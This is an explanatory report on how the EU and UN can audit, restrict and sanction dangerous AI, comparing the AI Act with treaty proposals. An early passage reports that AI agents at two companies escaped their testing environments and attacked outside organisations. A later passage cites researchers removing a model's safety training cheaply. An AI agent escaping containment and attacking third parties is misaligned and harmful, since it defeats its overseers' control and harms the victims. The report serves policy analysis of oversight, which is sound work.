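# Giving the EU and the UN Power to Audit and Restrict Dangerous AI

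## What the EU and the UN can do about AI today

The European Union (EU), which makes laws for its 27 member states, has got much further than the United Nations (UN) in controlling artificial intelligence that could do harm on a large scale. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has had the legal right to question the companies that build the most capable AI models, test those models, order them off the European market and fine companies that break the rules. The UN, which has 193 member states and for the most part makes no laws, has no such right over any AI company. It has a panel of scientists and a yearly conference on AI, both very new.

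The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms that makers of the most advanced models must now address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of human control over the AI itself. Some of these harms have already occurred on a small scale. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) at the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations.

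### Audit, restriction and sanction

People who call for "oversight" of AI often use the word to cover three separate powers. An audit power is a legal right to demand information about an AI system, test it, or inspect the place where a company builds or runs it. A restriction power is a legal right to order a company to change or limit an AI system, withdraw it from a market, or not release it. A sanction power is a legal right to penalise those who disobey, for instance by fining a company or imposing a trade ban on a state.

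For a restaurant inspector, entering the kitchen is an audit, closing it is a restriction, and fining the owner is a sanction. If a town let its inspector enter kitchens but do nothing else, the inspector could find rats but not act on them. With only the power to close kitchens, the inspector would have to rely on what owners chose to disclose.

Audits alone are also weak because a company may refuse access. The EU had this problem with Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the EU sought access for months before the company agreed to share the model in June 2026, when the enforcement powers had not yet begun. The same article quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that under the rules in force since August, refusing an information request, giving misleading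 answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". A company can therefore be fined for blocking the inspection of a model even if the model turns out to be harmless. A proposal for inspections is incomplete unless it includes consequences for refusing them.

### Whom each body can bind

The EU is mostly supranational when it regulates products and markets, meaning that it makes decisions that bind states or companies directly, without each state's consent to each decision. The UN is mostly intergovernmental, meaning that it acts through its member states and depends on them to carry out its decisions.

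Since August 2026, a chatbot on a shop's website has had to tell customers in the EU that they are talking to a machine. This rule comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Act is a "regulation", the type of EU law that applies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own version. Such regulations usually pass with the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, so they also bind countries whose governments voted against them. According to The Next Web, the Act's enforcement powers over makers of large AI models cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

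The UN has very limited direct enforcement power, as The Stack, a technology news site, noted when the UN opened its AI conference in July 2026. The UN typically serves as a forum where states negotiate treaties, then choose whether to ratify them and adopt them in their own law. For example, nearly every country has ratified the UN's Convention on the Rights of the Child, but the United States signed it and never ratified it. The convention therefore does not bind the United States, and no UN body can change that.

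Neither label fits perfectly, because the EU relies on national authorities for much of its enforcement and the UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state.

### The Commission, the AI Office and the Court of Justice

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and, in some fields, enforces them directly against companies. For AI it does this through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not an independent agency. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out that the AI Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and that it has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Act uses that term for models that can perform many kinds of task and that developers can build into many products. A model's "provider" is the company or body that develops it and places it on the market.

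The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of other parts of the Act. The AI Office enforces the chatbot rule where one company makes both the chatbot and the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. If a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model, a national authority generally enforces the rule. The European Commission says effective enforcement will depend on member states designating those authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

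The third relevant EU body is the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which has final authority to interpret EU law. A company that receives a Commission decision it thinks is unlawful can ask the EU's judges to annul it. The Commission's powers over AI therefore extend only as far as those judges allow, and no decision against OpenAI or Anthropic has come before them yet.

The Commission can audit and restrict AI models and fine the companies behind them. According to the law firm summary *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), it can request information and documents, get access to models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. RANE's *Brussels to Gain Enforcement Powers Over Most Capable AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, adds that it can have models withdrawn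 from the EU market.

In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the EU has so far used only the mildest part of its audit power. In October 2026 the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the summer's break-outs, including whether the agents had hit any organisation in the EU. In early December a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The power may not cover these cases, because the Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is an open question whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

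Staffing is a second constraint. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office (a different body from the UN's panel of 40), and the Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may matter as much as formal requests, since insiders know what the Office should ask for.

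In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The delay does not directly affect the EU's powers over general-purpose models.

### The General Assembly, the Security Council and the specialised agencies

Each member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly can pass resolutions to create committees, start negotiations and spend the UN's own budget, but it can only make recommendations to states.

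The UN Security Council has 15 members. If it finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions and make other decisions that bind every UN member. This makes it close to a supranational body, although it relies on states to carry out its decisions. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto any substantive decision.

The UN Security Council has discussed AI but has not yet ordered any action. All five permanent members spoke at a high-level meeting on 23 September 2026, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign minister wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent. China's ambassador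 called for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that fast progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue must be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Taken literally, Russia's position rules out a supranational regulator, and its veto alone could stop the Council from creating one.

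The specialised agencies are separate organisations that work alongside the UN and have their own treaties, members and budgets. Two that often come up in AI policy are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which deals with telecoms and technical standards, and UNESCO, which deals with education, science and culture. UN Secretary-General António Guterres thanked both for coordinating the secretariat behind the UN's AI conference (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Both agencies publish standards and recommendations, but neither can order an AI company to do anything.

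### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

A single resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created the UN's two new AI bodies. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025, and it covers only non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their main task is to write one summary report a year, "synthesizing and analysing existing research", which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel has no right to see a company's files or models. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory, meaning that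 it neither sets nor enforces rules.

Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations, saying that this would politicise the evidence. But the report, as quoted by The Stack, warns that without rigorous, independent outside assessment, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Any audit would have to happen largely in the United States and China, which both have a veto in the Security Council. According to the report's figures, as summarised by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent.

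The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the yearly conference, where governments and others meet "to discuss international cooperation" and share what has worked. The resolution limits it to two days and alternates it between Geneva and New York. The two co-chairs write a closing summary, which governments do not sign and which does not bind them.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres spoke of 193 nations stepping through the door together; the count in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* is delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

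- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it, beyond mere access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
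- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for working together.

None of the four is an agreement to inspect or restrict a model. The fourth comes closest, but it only makes the UN the host. The consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, suggest why. Governments, which would have to grant the UN any new power, were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

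Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, conclude from the Geneva meeting that the UN can bring people together but lacks the legal authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They are right about the UN's current mandate. They slightly overstate the absence of the United States, since a White House adviser spoke at the meeting. Still, the United States took part only at working level, which is a weak showing from the country with most of the computing power.

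The next Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their job is slightly bigger than their predecessors'. Under the resolution, they must consult governments and agree "common understandings on priority areas", and The Stack saw signs that UN leaders would push for the meeting to start considering a treaty. The resolution calls the Dialogue annual but sets a location only for 2026 and 2027, and it leaves the future of both bodies to a General Assembly review in the session that opens in September 2027.

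Guterres wants more than this. On 23 November 2026 he asked states for a global framework within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that states must use the panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation on evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Anyone drafting such a framework, or trying to widen the EU's existing powers, needs to know which of the three powers governments could realistically give each body, and whether those powers would work on a company or state that did not want to cooperate.

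## The proposals for stronger powers

Researchers, companies and governments have made many proposals to give an international body power over AI, and these vary widely in how much power the body would have. It helps to compare them by whom the body would bind, what its inspectors could see, who could order a restriction, what would happen after a breach, and which countries would have to join for the plan to work.

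Three recent proposals are fairly mild. Guterres wants states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks by late 2027 and to establish "independent, credible oversight", according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an international AI agency that would support common safety standards. OpenAI has suggested a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg.

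Three research groups have gone further and worked out detailed designs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries whose regulators meet an international standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) calls for public institutes to audit large models and for governments to pause the dangerous ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on the largest training runs, the long computations that produce a model.

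| Proposal | Whom it binds | Access for inspectors | Who decides on a restriction | What follows a breach | Who must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres's framework | For states to negotiate, but he wants companies held to account | Independent evaluation of powerful systems, details open | Open | Open | UN member states |
| Chesterman and Hall's agency | Nobody directly | No right of access; the agency supports shared testing methods | National governments, as now | No penalty proposed | A coalition of willing states, with the US and China needed later |
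| OpenAI's US-led body | Nobody, as described so far | None described, only information sharing | Governments, which would coordinate their policies | None described | The US and China |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | Countries, whose own laws then bind companies | The agency assesses regulators, and monitors companies if their government asks | National regulators | Loss of certification, and with it access to markets and possibly chips | Most large markets |
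| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Member states, and through them large developers | Public institutes study a model's inner workings during development | The institutes judge the risk and governments enforce the pause | Left to member states | The US and China |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Member states, and through them developers, chip owners and researchers | Inspectors on site, with access to training code and data | US and Chinese inspectors before training, a technical body during it | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | The US and China, then nearly every other country |

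Only Scher and colleagues propose giving an international body the power to stop work on a model. Trager and colleagues would leave that power with national regulators, and Scholefield and colleagues would divide it between safety institutes and governments. Guterres, OpenAI, and Chesterman and Hall have so far described nothing stronger than monitoring.

### Monitoring without the power to restrict

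The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom Guterres appointed in 2023, considered an AI agency in 2024 but did not recommend one. *Governing AI for Humanity*, its report, proposed lighter institutions, including the scientific panel and the yearly dialogue that the General Assembly later created. The advisers added that if the risks became more serious, states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce.

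Guterres made his call for a framework at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He said that countries needed credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses so they could learn from one another. The next day he asked the Security Council for "common baselines" for the most advanced systems, and said that the companies that build them must be accountable. In that speech, which Xinhua reported, he compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned trust because governments held their makers to account.

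That comparison suggests stronger powers than Guterres has asked for. Aviation authorities can ground a plane and medicines regulators can pull a drug from sale, but he has not said whether his overseers could do anything similar to an AI model. "Oversight" might mean inspectors in data centres or a committee that reads companies' reports. A year is enough time to negotiate a political declaration, but probably not a treaty that provides for inspectors. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries.

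Chesterman and Hall were both involved in the UN advisory body and now want the agency it did not recommend. Their agency would keep a global evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build up their regulators, and give countries a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. It would not "license every model", and none of the tasks they list would let it enter a company's premises or demand a model. They would build it on the network of government AI institutes, which already works on shared ways to measure and evaluate AI.

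Chesterman and Hall's most distinctive idea is to start before every country has agreed, because they think waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but do not think either should be able to delay the start. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries that could begin. They also argue that every government faces the same problem of private companies building powerful technology with little public supervision, and so reject the view that China is the main obstacle.

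This would make the agency much easier to found, but it wouldn't solve the problem Chesterman and Hall describe. They say that AI companies resist outside scrutiny and that voluntary commitments "cannot substitute for public authority". But their agency would have no public authority over those companies, most of which are in the two countries it could start without. The founding members could use access to their own markets as leverage, as the EU does, but Chesterman and Hall don't propose that the members do this together.

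OpenAI has asked for less over time. In spring 2023, according to Klein and Patrick (2024), its co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites around the world, and the founders wanted an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. The body that OpenAI suggested in May 2026 would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune. That account mentions no inspections or penalties.

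Altman returned to the subject in the Financial Times on 2 July 2026, calling for a "simple framework". Chesterman and Hall describe his proposal as a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others, and note that the UN does not appear in it. They concede that such a forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the outcome, since any body with real powers would use them on OpenAI. Meanwhile, the American government and some of the leading companies have chosen a voluntary approach at home, making a joint commitment in October 2026. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes this commitment as a path towards self-regulation.

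Britain's proposal is the newest. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and the EU, but it has no inspectors, and no court can enforce its members' political promises.

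A promise of "independent checks" is useful only if outsiders can tell whether a company has kept to a limit. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that they can, and that limits on developing and deploying the most advanced AI can be subject to verification, reporting and independent audit. Klein and Patrick's doubts are more political than technical. According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary, they think a new global agency is unrealistic for now because of rivalry between the great powers, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and the slow ratification of treaties. They expect non-binding agreements and declarations first, spread over many overlapping organisations, and hope these will prepare the ground for something firmer.

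### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues borrow their design mainly from aviation. Each country's own authority licenses its pilots and supervises its airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits the national authorities, but it does not ground planes. Other countries enforce the standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

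The AI version would work in much the same way:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards, and set up an International AI Organization to maintain them.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a national regulator the job of applying them.
3. The new organisation checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the regulator is able to enforce it. If so, it certifies the country.
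4. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain or depend on AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

The standards could require licences for models, developers and data centres. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, for instance 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware. The developer would also need a licence to operate, which would depend on its security and its record of obeying the rules. Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. A regulator could therefore stop a dangerous project by refusing the developer a licence, and the data centres would have to turn the project away.

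The main reason for certifying countries is secrecy. An inspector who sees enough of a model to judge whether it is safe may also learn how to build it. Trager and colleagues think that if an international body examined the most advanced companies, such secrets would probably leak, and that some governments would try to use the inspections to obtain them. Under their design, American officials would examine American companies and Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

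The weak point is that a government may not want to find fault with its own companies, particularly if it believes it is in a race with another country. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared nuclear inspections to the inspection of lifts and said that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from an outside inspector. They use the remark to explain why small countries might welcome outside inspectors, but it applies at least as well to the United States and China, whose companies nobody from outside would inspect. An auditor of regulators can spot a weak law or an understaffed office fairly easily, but would have much more trouble spotting that a regulator had gone easy on one company's model.

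A government that punishes another for breaking an agreement loses money and goodwill, so each would rather leave enforcement to the others. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest making trade restrictions on uncertified countries a condition of certification. Every certified country would then already have those restrictions in law, and governments that wanted to go easy on an offender would have to change the rules together. They admit that this version would take more political will to launch. It would also be fragile, because if a few large markets left, others could follow.

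The proposal covers only civilian AI, on the grounds that agreement on military AI is likely to be slower and harder. This leaves a large gap, because a government that disliked the standards could avoid them by moving a project into a military laboratory.

Trager and colleagues also leave open whether the organisation should belong to the UN. The Security Council's permanent members all want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and planes from crashing, but their interests in AI differ more. The organisation could instead be an independent non-profit body or a partnership between governments and private groups. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some seats on its board for whichever countries have the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

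*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) combines a similar idea with tighter control of hardware. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor national rules, and a separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would limit the spread of advanced chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Auditing models through public safety institutes

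Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and built a treaty out of the parts that they found most workable. It relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set a computing threshold, and developers of any model above it would face audits of three things:

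- The model: institutes or other public bodies would test it at intervals during its development, not just before release. They would have "grey or white box access", meaning that they could study some or all of its inner workings, where an ordinary user sees only its answers.
- The company's security: accredited private auditors could check whether thieves could steal the model.
- The company's management: private auditors could also check how it handles risk, and whether its staff take safety seriously.

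Developers would have to convince the institutes that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk. The institutes could ask for a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. That would close the gap in Trager and colleagues' design but make the treaty much harder for governments to accept.

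Scholefield and colleagues are inconsistent about who would have the power to restrict AI. Their abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but in their detailed recommendations the institutes judge the risk and the member states then "bear ultimate responsibility" for the pause. If the institutes found an American model too dangerous and the White House disagreed, the company would have to stop training under the version in the abstract. Under the detailed recommendations, training would continue, although the United States would be breaking the treaty. Anyone who adapts this proposal has to choose between the two versions, and governments will surely prefer to keep the final say.

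The auditors would often be in a similar position to Trager's national regulators. Scholefield and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Institutes would therefore have to accept each other's results, and China would have to rely on an American institute's results for American models. China had no official national institute when they wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that did some of the work of one. Partly to reduce suspicion between countries, Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could inspect sites to check whether countries are complying.

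A more basic difficulty is that tests don't settle whether a model is safe. The British institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous, because making a weapon takes much more than answers. Righetti recommends harder and more realistic tests, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices. A developer told to pause would cite this uncertainty in its defence, so the treaty would need to specify how much evidence justifies a pause.

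### A ban run by the United States and China

The draft by Scher and colleagues proposes far stronger powers than the other designs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving today's AI in use.

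An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how data centres use them, evaluate models and keep a list of permitted training methods. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

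The rules for a training run would depend on its size. Below 10²² operations, developers would face no restrictions. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the country would have to report the run in advance, provide the training code and let inspectors see the data under supervision. One inspector from the United States and one from China, both physically present, would then have to approve the run in writing. Above 10²⁴, the agreement would ban training except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit, so the ban would stop frontier development.

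To make the limits enforceable, countries would have to move all large groups of AI chips into facilities open to inspection within 120 days. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s can perform roughly 10²² operations a week, so someone who hid a cluster of that size at home would need about a hundred weeks to reach the banned level.

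Better algorithms would shorten the hundred weeks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, which would leave about eleven weeks after two years. They therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations, auditing people more closely than under any other proposal here.

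The technical body could order a pause if a training run showed worrying abilities or behaviour, but each Council member could veto its decisions. The United States and China could therefore each cancel a pause on a run in their own country. Either country could still prevent the other from starting a large run by having its inspector withhold approval. The power to restrict a run would thus be stronger before training begins than during it.

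The audit power has a similar weakness. Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a site it suspects, but the Council would have to approve it. Since the Council acts by consensus, the draft seems to let the United States or China block a search of its own territory. The authors also expect both countries to watch each other with their own intelligence agencies. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, but a small research project would be much easier to conceal.

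MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out what would happen after a suspected breach. The accused country would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the Council confirmed the breach, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Countries with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could also act themselves, through trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If everything else failed, or in an emergency, they could carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

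Countries outside the Council would have to obey all this without a vote. *Article III* of an earlier treaty draft, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave them much more say by having a conference of all members set policy, adopt the budget and elect the Council. Scher and colleagues chose a small Council because an agreement is easier to change when fewer countries have to consent. That is a reasonable argument about speed, but roughly 190 governments would have to let two others decide which AI they may build.

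Scher and colleagues acknowledge the plan's other drawbacks. It would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that the alternative is worse, since without an agreement between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Whether the plan is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and that no other industry could run such a risk. A reader who thinks the chance is far lower, or that companies will learn to control such systems in time, will find the plan very hard to justify.

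Governments are not close to accepting the proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still say, in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, that the political will does not exist. MIRI therefore suggests working towards it in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing inspection methods together.

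### Caps, joint laboratories and framework conventions

The idea of banning AI training above a computing limit predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a draft UN treaty for a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of computing. Members would meet at least once a year to revise the limit. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that a ban is in every country's interest, because no country gains from AI that could wipe out humanity.

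Some drafts would let a single international laboratory develop models larger than anyone else may build. Miotti and Wasil have proposed a "Multinational AGI Consortium" for this purpose, and the researcher Tolga Bilge has proposed a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory". This would keep some of the benefits of advanced AI, but it would also make the overseer a developer, with a reason to be lenient with itself. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory from the audits they propose.

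A "framework convention" is probably the easiest kind of treaty to start. Governments first sign a broad agreement, then negotiate separate protocols with the detailed duties, as they did with the UN's 1992 convention on climate change. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two legal researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend this for AI. To keep the first agreement from being too vague, they would list the protocols in it, set timelines for negotiating them, and set up a verification institution at the start. This would suit Guterres's deadline better than a full treaty, since states could agree on the outline within a year and negotiate inspections later, though they might never get that far.

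The protocols would also have to specify which models they cover, and the existing drafts differ widely. Miotti and Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ operations, while the campaign group PauseAI would start at 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many.

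## Deciding which AI systems the powers cover

A computing threshold is one way to define which AI systems a law covers. A rule can apply to a use of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. It can also apply to a model regardless of its use, or to the computing power ("compute") that trains or runs the model. The AI Act combines all three but relies less on compute than most of the treaty drafts do.

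### Uses, models and compute

Rules about uses are the easiest to justify, because each one targets a specific harm. If a city cut the housing benefits of residents with low "good behaviour" scores, a ban on social scoring would apply whether the city used the world's most capable model or a very simple one. The same ban would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since no company sells a model for that purpose. Authorities also have to watch a huge number of users, and they usually learn of a harmful use only after it has begun.

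Rules about models put the duty on the few companies that build the most capable ones, before anyone misuses them. An auditor can test one model instead of the thousands of products that other companies build on it. But people can change a model after its release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and do this on their own computer, where the developer cannot see it. By 2025 the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, far more than any inspectorate could test.

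A law can use compute to sort models, by counting the operations that went into training each one, or it can regulate the hardware itself, as Trager and colleagues propose to do by licensing large data centres. Hardware is a convenient target because it is expensive, bulky and concentrated. Gomes cites a 2024 finding that only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the processors that AI needs. But an inspector learns little about what chips are doing by counting them, and a small model can run on a laptop. Smugglers also get chips past controls. In 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced processors.

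Gomes argues that governments should not restrict open-weight models, because users would move to places where auditors can see even less. He proposes instead to build checks into chips so that they record what they run. The evidence that users would move is indirect, consisting mostly of chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot is a very different problem from a criminal who modifies a model. Chips with built-in checks would also take years to replace the ones already in use. Gomes's claim that no single target is enough is better supported.

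### How the AI Act combines them

The AI Act bans a few uses, puts duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and regulates general-purpose models separately. It uses compute only to classify these models and does not license chips or data centres.

| What the Act covers | Examples | Main enforcer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions | National authorities | 2 February 2025 |
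| Two newly banned uses | Sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, child sexual abuse material | National authorities | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in listed fields | Sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers | National authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Safety components of medical devices and lifts | National authorities | 2 August 2028 |
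| General-purpose models | Models that write text or make images | European Commission | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable of these models | European Commission | The same dates |

Several of these dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026 and added the two newest bans. These bans show how a rule about a use can extend to the maker of a general tool. A company breaks them if it sells a system meant to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system and it has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. An image generator sold to advertisers could therefore be illegal if customers could easily use it to make fake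 nude images of real people.

The legislators made an exception for testers who try to generate child abuse material to check a system's safeguards. Any ban on a dangerous output needs a similar exception, because otherwise an auditor could break the law by doing the audit.

High-risk uses fall into two groups. The first is AI used in listed fields where a bad decision can seriously harm someone, including education, hiring, credit, policing, migration and the courts. The second is AI used as a safety component in products that already need outside approval. In both groups, providers will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and let people oversee the system.

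The European Union said it delayed these duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were behind schedule. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but mean the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready.

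Even after those dates, many systems will stay outside the rules for a while. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, so companies have a reason to launch early. Software that changes often may soon lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

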